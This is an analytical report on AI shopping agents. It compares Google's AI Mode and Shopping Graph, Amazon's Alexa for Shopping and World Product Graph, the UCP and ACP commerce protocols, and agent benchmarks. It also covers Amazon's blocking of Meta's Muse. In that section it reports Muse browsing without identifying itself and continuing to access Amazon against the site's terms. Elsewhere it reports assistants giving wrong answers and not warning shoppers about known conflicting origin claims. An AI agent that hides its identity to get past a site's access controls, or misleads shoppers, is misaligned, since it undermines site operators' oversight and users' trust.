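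Productrise also used short keyword searches, such as "1/2 inch plywood". Google says searches in AI Mode are about three times as long as ordinary ones, and a full question about a filter might bring up more or fewer products.

Productrise also found that only about 0.8% of the products in ordinary search appeared in AI Mode for the same search. That share could hardly have been more than 5%, because AI Mode showed so few products, so roughly one in six of AI Mode's products also appeared in ordinary search. The true share may be higher, because Productrise matched products by title, and the two kinds of search often give the same product different titles.

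In August, Productrise repeated the comparison using Google's own product identifiers. When both AI Mode and ordinary search showed products, AI Mode showed an average of 3.9, of which an average of 0.94, or nearly a quarter, also appeared in ordinary search.

### Whether AI Mode finds the cheapest

In its August study, Productrise also compared the first price that each kind of search showed for the same product on the same day, and found that AI Mode's was 21.6% higher on average. PPC Land points out that the comparison uses the first offer a shopper sees, not the cheapest one available.

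The average makes the problem look more widespread than it was. Based on the study's figures, prices in AI Mode and ordinary search were the same for about 62% of the matched products, while AI Mode's price was higher for 26% and lower for 12%. When AI Mode's price was higher, the median difference was 22.2% but the average was 88.5%, which Productrise attributes to extreme cases, such as a used item in ordinary search matched with a new one in AI Mode.

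The first seller also differed for about half of the matched products. If AI Mode listed Shop C's $20 filter first, the owner of the Ostrel 40 would have to open the panel to find Shop D's for $17.

Search Engine Journal cautions that the study concentrated on products Productrise already monitors, and that the company doesn't describe the searches as a random sample of people's searches. The study also counted only one kind of product row in ordinary search. It is therefore stronger evidence that AI Mode doesn't reliably put the cheapest seller first than it is of how much extra the average shopper pays.

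Shoppers may not check, either. Citation Labs' *The Funnels New Gatekeeper* (2026), a usability study of people researching major purchases, found that participants accepted the suggested shortlist more readily in AI Mode than in standard search. People may take less care over a $20 filter, so they might check it even less.

### How Google handles the purchase

Google can also track the price of an item for a shopper, who chooses the exact size and colour and sets a budget. Google notifies the shopper when the price falls within that budget. At some shops, Google can then buy the item on the shop's site with Google Pay, after the shopper confirms the purchase and delivery details. This checkout feature launched in November 2025 with Wayfair, Chewy, Quince and some Shopify merchants in the United States.

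Price tracking depends more on fresh data than ordinary search does, because a shopper may never hear about a price cut that lasts only an afternoon if the data is updated too slowly.

Google can place automated calls to nearby shops to ask whether they have a product, what it costs and whether there are any promotions. It then sends the shopper a summary with stock information from other local shops. The calls can find stock that is missing from the Shopping Graph, since a small parts dealer may have an OF-4 without ever having sent Google a record of it. However, the service began with toys, electronics, and health and beauty products, so Google might not call the dealer about a filter.

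Search Engine Land's *Google Search Universal Cart, expands UCP and AP2* reports that shoppers can add products to Google's Universal Cart from different Google services and pay with Google Wallet, and that the first merchants include Nike, Sephora, Target, Walmart and Wayfair. Google planned to introduce the cart in Search and the Gemini app in the United States in the summer of 2026, and in YouTube and Gmail later. The owner of the Ostrel 40 could then put a filter from one shop and batteries from another in the same cart.

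The cart is also supposed to find the best price and show which shop has the item. Its warning about incompatible parts would help someone who had picked the OF-5 by mistake, but Google's example involves computer parts, whose makers publish detailed specifications that software can compare, such as the type of socket a processor needs. Vacuum cleaner filters may have no such specification, in which case the cart would need a list of compatible models.

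Google also plans to let agents pay within limits the shopper sets beforehand. The shopper would name the brands, the products and the most the agent can spend, and the agent would buy only if it found a match. Telling such an agent to "buy a filter that fits" would be riskier than telling it to "buy an OF-4 for up to $18", because the agent would have to work out which filter fits.

### Amazon's search box

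Amazon's search box mainly searches the company's own catalogue. Amazon says the software now tries to infer what a customer wants to buy instead of just matching keywords. The company lists reviews, price, availability, delivery speed, return rates, and browsing and shopping history among the signals it uses to help people find products.

If the owner bought the Ostrel 40 on Amazon, Amazon could find the missing model number in the order history. It could also give a lower rank to filters that customers keep returning. Amazon hasn't disclosed whether it uses order history or return data in this way.

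Amazon's image search, Lens, finds products in Amazon's store that look like the one in a photograph. As with Google's image search, the closest visual match may be the wrong size, such as a few millimetres too wide.

### What Alexa for Shopping does

Amazon introduced Rufus, an AI shopping assistant, in 2024 and merged it with Alexa+ in May 2026 to form Alexa for Shopping. The assistant is free for any signed-in customer, even without a Prime subscription or an Echo speaker, according to *Alexa pour vos Achats promet le meilleur prix* (2026), an article on Le Recul, a French site that checks the promises of AI products. Alexa for Shopping reached France on 13 November, the day Reuters published its story about the World Product Graph.

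Customers can ask the assistant to compare products, summarise reviews, fill a cart from past orders or buy something once it drops to a given price. In October, Amazon announced that American customers could also use it to edit shopping lists, change delivery instructions, ask about refunds and pause regular deliveries. Many of these tasks depend more on Amazon's records of the customer than on its records of products.

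The assistant can also show a year of price history, which helps shoppers judge whether a price is good. Le Recul looked up the prices of five products on 28 November, just after Black Friday, using an independent price tracker. Amazon had charged less for four of them at some point in the previous 12 months. For three of its own devices, Amazon had calculated the advertised discount from the highest price on record.

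Amazon said in October that more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping over the previous year. Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* that interactions grew by 570% in a year. In 2025, Amazon reported more than 250 million users for Rufus. These totals could include people who tried the assistant only once, and the merger with Alexa may have added some users.

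The figure isn't directly comparable to Google's claim of more than one billion monthly users for AI Mode. People use AI Mode for more than shopping, and a monthly count leaves out those who use it only a few times a year.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that American customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't. This doesn't show that the assistant caused the extra spending, because people may be more likely to ask for help with a $400 vacuum cleaner than with a $22 filter.

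### How Amazon's assistant would answer

Amazon says the assistant answers questions on a product's page using the listing, customer reviews, and other customers' questions and answers. A moderator on Amazon's seller forum said it also uses the wider catalogue and information from across the web. So even if Amazon has no stored link between the Ostrel 40 and the OF-4, the assistant could find a review that says "fits my Ostrel 40 perfectly".

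Reviews are weaker evidence than a parts list. A reviewer may own an Ostrel 40 Plus and have left out the "Plus", or may have forced the filter in. If ten reviewers say the filter fits and two say it doesn't, the assistant has to choose between them or report the disagreement.

Sometimes an assistant has no data to retrieve. In 2025, Seller_Ggt6s7zXEwLbA complained in *Rufus Giving False Information / Raising "Features" Not Part of Product Details* that Rufus was raising the question of whether a refrigerator magnet leaves residue when removed. The seller said that Amazon's product form doesn't ask for this, so sellers have nowhere to put the answer. This is only one seller's account, but the same thing could easily happen with a filter if the form has no field for compatible machines.

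If asked the price, the assistant would probably answer $22, although Shop D charges $17. Le Recul says that the French version of the assistant compares only Amazon's offers and that every recommendation leads to an Amazon page. In the United States, the assistant can also find other shops' goods through Buy for Me, but that service is meant for products that Amazon doesn't sell itself. Since Amazon stocks the OF-4, Shop D's cheaper one might not appear there either.

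### The complaint about wrong answers

In Le Recul's French version, the document that Reuters saw states that many of Rufus's answers are factually wrong or incomplete, and that customers lack the expertise to notice. The Jerusalem Post carries Reuters' milder summary, that the assistant often provides inaccurate information.

A customer who asks which filter fits usually doesn't know, so the wrong answer, "OF-5", sounds as convincing as the right one, "OF-4", until the parcel arrives. Incomplete answers are even harder to catch. If the assistant correctly recommends the OF-4 but doesn't mention a washable version that would last for years, the customer has no reason to complain.

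As early as 2024, Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon’s Shopping AI Is Confident and Wrong* reported that Rufus had begun to recommend specific products and was often wrong. Amazon has since changed the assistant a great deal, so the article is poor evidence about the current version.

Amazon's reply to the document also came through Reuters. According to Le Recul, the company told the agency that the draft's usage figures were badly out of date and that its own data showed about 97% accuracy worldwide. InternetUA does not mention that the data is Amazon's own.

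### What 97% could mean

The percentage could refer to whole answers or to the separate statements in them, and the difference is large. If an answer contains five statements, each with a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.97 multiplied by itself five times, or about 86%. (This assumes that an error in one statement makes errors in the others no more likely.)

An assistant's overall accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose one question in ten is about fit, and the assistant gets 75% of those right. If it gets 99.4% of the other questions right, its overall accuracy is still 97%. Many of those other questions may be easy, such as when a parcel will arrive. A customer who asks only whether spare parts fit would get a wrong answer a quarter of the time.

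Some questions have no agreed answer to check against. In the Amazon Science position paper *Retrieval-augmented generation must move beyond factual grounding to represent diverse opinions*, Aduri (2026) criticises designers of retrieval-augmented systems for assuming that every query has a correct answer. Amazon's examples of questions for its assistant include "Are these golf clubs right for me?" Leaving such questions out of an evaluation, or marking an answer as accurate if it contains no false statement, would probably raise the score.

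The score also depends on who checks the answers. Amazon invites customers to press a thumbs-down button when an answer is wrong or unhelpful. If the document is right, customers miss many of the errors, so a score based on their complaints would be too high. Trained reviewers with the manufacturers' parts lists would give a much better estimate, at least for questions about fit. It isn't known which method Amazon used.

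Even if the 97% figure is fair, the assistant would still make many mistakes. Amazon says the assistant has helped customers "billions of times", and 3% of a billion is 30 million. The document and the reply may therefore both be accurate, especially if the document described an older version of the assistant.

### Why better data could allow cheaper models

The World Product Graph could let Amazon run its assistant on cheaper models, according to Slashdot's *Amazon's Plan to Index the World's Online Shopping Data* (2026), a short summary of the Reuters story. This is apparently the document's second reason for collecting better data. InternetUA also mentions the assistant's high computing costs.

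The cost of an answer depends mostly on the size of the model and on how many tokens (words or parts of words) it reads and writes. If no link between the Ostrel 40 and the OF-4 is stored, the assistant can rely on a large model, which is more likely than a small one to have learned an obscure part number in training, or it can have a model read manuals and reviews every time somebody asks. With a stored link, ordinary database software can find the OF-4 at almost no cost, and a small model only has to turn the result into a sentence.

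The saving could be large. Suppose, using invented prices, that a large model costs $2 per million tokens and a small one costs $0.20. Using the large model to read 15,000 tokens of manuals and reviews would cost 3 cents, while using the small one to read a 500-token record would cost a hundredth of a cent. A billion questions would cost $30 million with the first method and $100,000 with the second.

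The net saving would be smaller because Amazon would first have to build the graph, which means paying to crawl, match and check millions of products that nobody ever asks about. Thousands of customers could benefit from a link for a popular machine that the software establishes once, but if only one customer a year asks about a filter, it may well be cheaper to have a model read the manual on request.

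Amazon says its assistant has a knowledge graph of product attributes and customer preferences, and a router that draws on a mix of models to answer questions. The router could presumably send a question about fit to a small model if the graph holds the answer and to a larger one if it doesn't. A more complete graph would then let it use the small model more often.

Models given the same good data can still choose different products. In *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog*, Manic (2026) had three of Anthropic's Claude models choose from the same 20 products, 1,980 times in all, and each model chose a different product most often. A small model with the right record should answer "Which filter fits?" as well as a large one, because that question usually has a right answer. But "Which vacuum cleaner should I buy?" calls for judgement, so a switch to a cheaper model could change which products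 Amazon recommends.

### Independent tests

Most outside tests of the two assistants have not measured accuracy. For Amplifying's *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing*, researchers asked AI Mode and ChatGPT 132 shopping questions three times each, for a total of 792 conversations. AI Mode and ChatGPT agreed on the best product only 47% of the time. Disagreement doesn't prove that either was wrong, since two vacuum cleaners can both be reasonable choices.

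Amplifying also counted 38 "price violations" in the same data, presumably recommendations that broke a limit in the question, such as "under $1000". If each occurred in a different conversation, just under 5% of conversations had one. This count is closer to a test of accuracy, because anyone can check a price against a limit.

In November 2026, the analysis firm SmartScout asked AI assistants about eight kinds of products and counted how many of the 24 best-selling brands each one named. Amazon's assistant named 13, as many as ChatGPT and more than Gemini, Le Recul reports. An assistant scores higher on this test by recommending what already sells well. If a small manufacturer made the best filter for the Ostrel 40, recommending it would not raise an assistant's score.

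Le Recul also compared Amazon's prices for its five products with those of other shops. Two were cheaper elsewhere, two cost the same, and one was clearly cheaper on Amazon. This supports its verdict that Amazon exaggerates when it promises the "best price", but five products is a very small sample. Le Recul also didn't use the assistant from a customer account, so it didn't test the assistant's answers.

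A July 2026 Columbia University study examined "Made in USA" claims, which can be verified, on Amazon and Walmart. The researchers found that the companies' assistants could identify conflicting information about where some products came from. Leong (2026), in *Amazon And Walmart AI Ignore 'Made In USA' Retail Fraud, Study Claims*, reports that the companies still didn't warn shoppers. Amazon disputes the study's conclusions, according to News 12's *Columbia report questions how Amazon, Walmart AI shopping tools handle* (2026).

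If the researchers are right, some of the failures have little to do with missing data. The assistant could find the contradiction when asked about it, but most shoppers wouldn't think to ask. Similarly, Amazon might have enough data to show that the OF-5 doesn't fit an Ostrel 40 and still let the customer order it without a warning.

Nobody seems to have published a test that compares both assistants' answers to a large set of questions about spare parts with manufacturers' lists. Such a test wouldn't be hard to run, since a few hundred machines with known parts would be enough to estimate how often each assistant names the wrong part.

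### Where the sale takes place

Jassy expects Alexa for Shopping to be the main agent that people use to shop on Amazon. He told analysts in October that few customers do much shopping through outside agents yet, because the experience is "still not great". He argued that Amazon's assistant already has a customer's purchase history, address and payment details. The owner of the Ostrel 40 could therefore order the $22 filter in a few seconds without opening an account at an unfamiliar shop, and some people would pay the extra $5 for that convenience.

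Google is trying to make buying from other shops equally easy with Google Pay and Universal Cart. But it doesn't stock vacuum cleaner filters, so it has to send the owner, or at least the order, to a shop that does. That could be Shop C or Shop D, depending on which one Google shows first and whether the owner looks any further. Amazon mainly completes sales in its own store, so its assistant only needs to get the $22 filter into the cart.

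## Whether shopping agents need a central product database

A central product database gives its owner power over shopping agents only if they can't easily do without it. An agent looking for an Ostrel 40 filter could instead read shops' web pages when asked, or send each shop a structured query and compare the replies.

Researchers have compared these approaches on simulated shops, mostly with AI models that have since been replaced. There is less evidence from real shops, and most of what is known about rival catalogues comes from the companies that own them.

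### Reading shop pages live

An agent that reads pages live works much like a person. It opens Shop C's website, types "Ostrel 40 filter" into the search box, opens the likely results, notes the price and does the same at Shop D. It sees the same prices as any other visitor, and the shops don't have to build anything new.

In *WebMall*, Peeters, Steiner and colleagues (2025) built four simulated electronics shops with different layouts and filled them with 4,421 offers from real shops' websites. The 91 tasks included finding the cheapest offer for a named phone and every processor compatible with a given motherboard. The agent could take up to 50 steps per task, such as clicking or typing. A search counted as complete only if the agent returned all the right offers and no wrong ones.

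The results now include GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. With the best settings for each kind of task, it completed 69% of the searches for specific products, 64% of those with vague requirements (including searches for compatible parts) and 63% of those for the cheapest offer. It also completed every task that involved only filling a cart or checking out, except when it worked from screenshots alone, which suggests that checkout is no longer the main difficulty, at least in a simulated shop.

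GPT-5.4 took two to three minutes per task and cost 34 to 56 cents, depending on the settings. At 50 cents, searching only four shops costs 2.5% of the price of a $20 filter. Qwen 3.6 Plus, an open-weight model, cost 7 to 12 cents per task but was slower and usually less accurate.

Shopping agents may also be unable to access real websites. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) used two programs that openly identified themselves to request the home pages of 555 sites, all belonging to named clients of two payment companies. At 18.9% of the sites, neither program could read the home page; among retail sites, the figure was 29.2%. The test took place on one day from one location in Canada, and some of the unreadable sites might admit an agent whose identity they could verify.

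A readable page may also leave out what the shopper needs to know. In a second test, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues checked whether 330 online shops, nearly all of them retailers, gave enough information to work out the full cost of an order. Only 18 did, and the others most often left out the tax. The true number is probably higher, because an audit found that the automated checks tended to miss terms that the pages stated. When prices are close, a missing charge can hide which shop is cheaper. If Shop D charges $5 for delivery and Shop C delivers free, Shop D's $17 filter costs more in total than Shop C's $20 one.

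A central database built from the same pages would have the same gap.

### Asking each shop through a shared protocol

Google and Shopify developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shared set of rules for agents and shops. A shop that supports it publishes a profile at a fixed address on its own website, listing the kinds of requests its system can answer. The August 2026 version of UCP's *Catalog* specification defines one request for searching the shop's products, another for looking up products by identifier, and a third for getting one product's full details.

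For the filter, an agent's search could look like this:

```
{
  "query": "Ostrel 40 filter",
  "context": { "address_country": "US", "currency": "USD" },
  "filters": { "price": { "max": 2000 } }
}
```

The price limit is in cents. Shop D's reply, much shortened, might be:

```
{
  "products": [{
    "id": "prod_771",
    "title": "Ostrel OF-4 filter",
    "variants": [{
      "price": { "amount": 1700, "currency": "USD" },
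      "availability": { "available": true }
    }]
  }]
}
```

The agent no longer has to work out which number on a page is the price. The answer should also be current because it comes from the shop's own system, but the format can't guarantee this. According to the 2026 paper *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce*, a message can follow all the rules of such a protocol and still contain stale or false information.

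Mistakes can come from the agent's request itself. For example, the shop may ignore the price limit if the agent leaves out the currency, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Catalog Search Capability*.

The same specification describes a search of "the business's product catalog", so each search covers one shop. Shops must accept their own product identifiers in a lookup, but accepting others is optional. Shops C and D may therefore return the OF-4 under unrelated identifiers, leaving the agent to decide whether it is the same filter. The specification's example reply includes sizes, stock and ratings, but no links to compatible products.

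Few large companies seem to have adopted UCP so far. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found a UCP profile on 28 of the 429 sites they could check, or 6.5%, and 21 of those 28 used the same e-commerce platform. The sample included hotels and sports venues and favoured big brands, so it probably understates adoption among small online shops. Shopify turns UCP on by default for its merchants and gives each store its own address for agents' queries.

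Google's *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates* explains that product search is an optional capability, so a shop with a UCP profile may not offer it.

Amazon joined the council that steers UCP in April 2026, along with Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe, according to an announcement by the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026). This gives Amazon a say in the protocol's future, but it doesn't show that Amazon's own store will respond to requests from other companies' agents.

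The harder problem is knowing which shops to ask. The profile's address begins with the shop's own web address, so an agent that doesn't have Shop D's web address can't find its profile. Asking every shop isn't practical either. Asking the 400,000 merchants that Amazon claimed for Shop Direct in March one at a time, at a tenth of a second each, would take about 11 hours. The agent could send many requests at once, but thousands of clothes shops would still have to process a request for vacuum cleaner filters.

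Salesforce's software runs many companies' online shops. According to its *Configuration and Discovery*, platforms such as Google use a shop's UCP profile to learn what its system supports, while product discovery is "platform-specific". UCP can therefore replace much of the work of reading a shop's pages, but agents still need another way to find the shop.

### OpenAI's protocol starts with an index

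The other main protocol, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), comes from Stripe, OpenAI and Meta, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. ACP has merchants send in their catalogues beforehand so that agents can find shops.

Under OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* instructions, a merchant sends a file of all its products, ideally once a day, and reports changes during the day. When a shopper asks for something, ChatGPT searches OpenAI's index of these products. Only merchants that OpenAI has approved can take part. This arrangement is much like Google's Merchant Center, so OpenAI is building its own central product database.

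ACP also lets an agent check out. ChatGPT sends the shop the item's identifier, the quantity and the delivery address, if it has one. The shop's system returns the price, tax, delivery options, total and any out-of-stock warning. If the shopper goes ahead, the shop receives a payment token with an expiry date and a maximum amount. The shop takes the payment itself and can still refuse the order.

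This exchange can correct an old price. If OpenAI's index lists Shop D's filter at $17 but the shop has since raised the price to $19, the shopper sees $19 before paying. It can't correct every mistake, though. If the index wrongly lists the filter as out of stock, ChatGPT may never contact Shop D.

OpenAI had introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) with Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy inside ChatGPT. On 24 March 2026 it shifted its focus to helping shoppers decide what to buy, as described in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). The company said the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough and that merchants could use their own checkouts, Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported. At the same time, it expanded ACP to support catalogues sent in by merchants, according to TechInformed.

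OpenAI pulled back from handling purchases but put more effort into its product index. One company's decision is weak evidence about agents in general, but it suggests that a shared protocol hadn't removed the need for an index.

### The same tasks by different routes

The best direct comparison is *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025), which used the WebMall shops and their 91 tasks to test four ways for agents to get the same product information. One agent browsed the shops' pages. Another searched a single index of pages crawled from all four shops. A third queried each shop separately through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to use outside software, but each shop had its own format for requests and replies. The fourth used NLWeb, which lets each shop accept questions in ordinary language and reply in Schema.org's shared vocabulary.

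The researchers ran each agent with GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. These are the averages across all four models:

| Route | Tasks completed | F1 score | Time per task | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing pages | 57% | 0.67 | 291 seconds | 241,000 | $0.52 |
| One index of all four shops | 68% | 0.77 | 50 seconds | 47,000 | $0.10 |
| Each shop, in its own format | 62% | 0.75 | 62 seconds | 140,000 | $0.27 |
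| Each shop, in a shared format | 64% | 0.76 | 53 seconds | 71,000 | $0.10 |

Most of the improvement came from not having to browse. The central index scored only 0.01 higher in F1 than the shared format, was three seconds faster, and cost the same. With four shops, an agent could therefore do nearly as well by querying each shop separately. But that takes at least four queries, and more with every shop added, whereas one query to the index covers them all.

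The index also gave no clear advantage on vague requests, which include questions about compatible parts. Average F1 scores were 0.61 for the index, 0.63 for browsing and 0.66 for the shared format. With GPT-5, the strongest of the four models, the index scored highest at 0.82, followed by browsing at 0.78.

This index contained the text of shops' pages but no stored links between products, so the test can't show whether a product graph would help with compatibility. It shows only that gathering pages in one place doesn't reliably solve the problem.

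The routes also led to different mistakes. In the runs with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, agents using the index missed 147 correct offers and returned 96 wrong ones. Agents querying each shop in its own format missed 99 but returned 330 wrong ones. Many of the wrong offers were near misses, such as a set of memory sticks instead of a single stick with the same total capacity. Agents also sometimes treated "more than" as "equal to".

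### What newer models may have changed

Newer models have made some of these results out of date. With the same kind of browsing agent, GPT-5 averaged 522 seconds per task, and GPT-5.4 averaged 165. GPT-5 completed 67% of the cart and checkout tasks by browsing, and GPT-5.4 completed them all. The speed advantage of structured access has therefore probably shrunk.

Agents have improved less at finding every correct offer. The browsing agent completed 75% of the searches for the cheapest offer with GPT-5 but 63% with GPT-5.4. This suggests that a stronger model doesn't automatically find every shop's offer, but it doesn't show that the newer model is worse, because there were only 26 such tasks and the two papers average their results differently. Nobody seems to have published the four-way comparison with models released since GPT-5.4.

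The WebMall tests also leave out two of the main difficulties on the real web. The agents already knew which four shops to search, so the tests understate how useful an index would be for finding new ones. The shops were also simulated, so the index looks more accurate than it would in a real market, where prices change constantly. Steiner and colleagues cite an earlier test on live websites, DeepShop, in which an agent with an index scored about ten points higher than one that browsed, though its scores fell on more complex comparisons.

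Most other tests of shopping agents can't settle whether a central database is necessary, because they give the agent one. *ShoppingBench* (2025) found a significant performance gap among 17 AI agents on tasks such as using vouchers and keeping to a budget, all within one simulated shop. *RealWorldShop* (2026) uses 3.28 million products from a single shopping platform. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) set 662 tasks with real Amazon products and hid some of the shopper's requirements in a profile or behind a question the agent had to ask. An agent with perfect product data could still fail such a test, just as it could buy the wrong filter because it never asked which vacuum cleaner the shopper owns.

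*AgenticShop* (2026) similarly criticises earlier tests for keeping agents within predefined platforms. In *ShoppingComp*, Tou, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 145 shopping problems about products on the open web. The agents had trouble checking several requirements at once and reasoning from contradictory sources. A central database might help by resolving some of those contradictions beforehand, but it could also store the wrong answer and give it to every agent.

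### Who else holds product data

Shopify also has a large product database, probably the one most open to outside agents. Shopify's *Selling everything, everywhere, all at once* (June 2026) describes its Catalog as "spanning billions of products". Productsup's figure for October was over a billion, and neither source explains what counts as a product. Shopify includes its merchants' eligible products by default and supplies them to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, among others. Brands that don't use Shopify for their own sites can pay to add their products under what The Keyword calls the Agentic plan.

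Shopify's *Global Catalog MCP* describes a single service through which developers can search all of this. Shopify groups different merchants' offers for the same product under one identifier. If Shops C and D both used Shopify, a single search could return the OF-4 with both prices, and the agent wouldn't have to match the products itself.

The service is less helpful for checking whether a product fits. An agent can filter by colour, size and target gender but not by other attributes, so it has to put "fits Ostrel 40" in the search text and rely on a merchant having written something similar. Shopify infers some details, including technical specifications, and warns developers that these vary in accuracy. It also limits each search to 1,000 results and tells developers not to use the service for bulk export, so a rival could query the catalogue but would struggle to copy it.

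Shopify says that AI searches using its catalogue lead to purchases twice as often as those using scraped data. It doesn't explain how it measured this, and it has an obvious interest in the result. The shoppers in the two groups may also have been looking for different things.

OpenAI's index is harder to judge because OpenAI doesn't state in its instructions to merchants how many products the index contains. Some of the data comes through Shopify, so the index overlaps with Shopify's database.

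Walmart has a large catalogue, but a current count is hard to find. In autumn 2025 it agreed to make everything except fresh food available through Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, according to Forrester's *A Holiday Season Gift-Wrapped In Agentic Commerce*. OpenAI's change of course disrupted that plan, and by March 2026 Walmart appeared to be rethinking how it would work with ChatGPT, Digital Commerce 360 reported. Unlike Shopify's catalogue, Walmart's exists mainly to sell goods through its own shop. An agent could use it to find out what Walmart charges for a filter, but not whether Shop D is cheaper.

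### What a central database adds

The three routes have different strengths, and an agent can combine them:

| | Reading pages live | Asking each shop | One central database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Open each site, search it and read the results | Read each shop's profile, send a query and compare the replies | Send one query, then check the price with the shop |
| Coverage | Sites that the agent knows and can open | Shops that the agent knows and that support the protocol | Whatever the owner has collected |
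| Age of the data | As current as the page | As current as the shop's system | Minutes to weeks |
| Average cost in the four-shop test | $0.52 | $0.10 to $0.27 | $0.10, not counting the cost of building the index |
| Typical errors | Overlooked offers, misread pages | Near misses, unmatched products | Missing offers, old prices |

The clearest benefit of a central database is that it helps an agent find unfamiliar shops. An agent can't compare Shop D's price until it has found Shop D. However, an ordinary web search for "Ostrel OF-4 filter" might also turn up the shop. Agents need some kind of index to shop widely, but an index of web pages may be enough for a product with a distinctive part number.

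A product database is more useful when an agent has many offers to compare. The database's owner can match listings once and reuse the result for every shopper, while an agent without it has to repeat the work each time. A good model can match three or four listings as it shops. For a common product with hundreds of sellers, matching them all would be slow and expensive, and the agent would probably stop before it had seen every offer.

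An agent may need only one page to answer a question about fit. If Ostrel's website lists the OF-4 filter under the Ostrel 40, an agent can read that in a few seconds. But a brand's site may leave out rivals' filters and older machines. A database that gathered links from manufacturers, parts dealers and old manuals could fill those gaps. It could also save an agent from searching dozens of manufacturers' sites to identify the machine a loose filter belongs to.

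The agent is better off getting the final price from the shop, even if it found the filter in a central database, because delivery and tax can depend on the shopper's address. The database's stock information may also be out of date. UCP and ACP both leave the final decision on an order to the shop's own system, so an agent can use one company's database to find the filter and still buy it from someone else.

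One company can't easily keep price and stock data to itself, because a shop that wants as many buyers as possible to see the data can send the same feed to Google, OpenAI and Amazon. But a company that gathered information about fit and checked that it was reliable could have data that rivals couldn't get by asking shops for another feed. If Amazon can build such a collection, it would be the part of Amazon's plan that agents would find hardest to replace.

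## Who may use the data, and what each company gains

Google uses the Shopping Graph mostly in its own services and doesn't seem to have published terms under which an outside agent could search the whole database. Amazon has blocked other companies' shopping agents from its store and sued one of those companies. No reporting on the World Product Graph so far mentions a plan to supply its data to outside agents.

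The court case is the best-documented part of the dispute because judges examined how the agent worked. The companies' motives are harder to establish, since most of the evidence about them comes from their executives and rivals.

### What Google offers developers

A developer building an agent that finds spare parts might want it to look up the OF-4 in Google's Shopping Graph. Any instructions Google has published for doing this are hard to find, whereas Shopify has published instructions for searching its merchants' products with an agent.

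The report that Google is offering its catalogue to agent developers comes from a LinkedIn post by Heiko Hotz in September 2026. Hotz wrote that "agentic commerce runs on grounding data", meaning facts that an AI model can look up, and described Google as one of the best partners in the field. But Rijo points out that Hotz was writing from his own account and announced no new product or policy. Hotz explained why the data is valuable but not how developers could get it.

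Rijo thinks Hotz was addressing retailers that want help building a shopping assistant. Google Cloud had made a similar pitch to retailers in January, when it named the Shopping Graph among the assets it could offer them. It also introduced tools for retailers, including a shopping agent, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches agentic commerce tools, Universal Commerce Protocol*.

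Google describes in detail only access to a merchant's own records. Google's *Merchant API MCP Access Service (Alpha)* describes an early test version of a service that connects AI agents to a merchant's Merchant Center account. An agent can use it to find out why Google rejected a product, write performance reports and make limited changes. Shop C could use it to fix its Ostrel 40 listing, but not to look up what Shop D charges for the filter.

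The retail tools also use Merchant Center data. Under Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience- Essentials Additional Terms of Service*, a retailer authorises the service to read and process its product feeds and account settings, and can withdraw that permission at any time. This permission does not give the retailer access to anyone else's data.

Google lists Search, advertisements, YouTube and generative AI features, all its own services, as examples of where it may use information from the Shopping Graph. It may have private agreements that give large customers wider access, but small developers appear to have no public way to search the graph's 60 billion listings.

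### The agents Amazon has blocked

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can browse the web and buy things, on 8 September 2026. Twelve days later, people using it on Amazon began to see a notice that "continued access by an unauthorised AI agent" violated the company's conditions of use. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that the company had already asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant. Meta refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026).

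Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for blocking Meta's Muse AI agent. It complained that Meta hadn't told it Muse would use the store, that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, and that Muse seemed to capture customers' login details, according to The News International's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (2026). Meta said the agent cannot see secure login details or card information. Both companies could be right if Meta's systems handle a password without showing it to the AI model, but no independent test of this seems to be public.

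The complaint about identification would be easier to resolve. A browser normally sends each website a short label, called a user-agent string, that indicates what kind of software it is. An agent could put its name there, but a shop can use the same label to block it, so the agent's developer has a reason to leave the name out.

The evidence about Grok is thinner. On 15 October, an X user posted a screenshot of a similar warning, which appeared when Elon Musk's shopping agent, Grok Bot, tried to buy something on Amazon. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026) ("Amazon, the agents' strictest father") reports that Musk advised the user to have Grok Bot shop elsewhere for cheaper goods. InternetUA dates the blocks on both Grok and Muse to September, but the screenshot suggests October for Grok.

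Amazon may intend a general ban on other companies' shopping agents. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy, by contrast, have agreed to work with Muse, according to *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (Herrera, 2026). *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Walmart has introduced purchase approvals and privacy safeguards for shopping agents. This suggests that a retailer can address at least some of the security concerns without keeping agents out, although Walmart may also accept more risk because it has more to gain from taking customers from Amazon.

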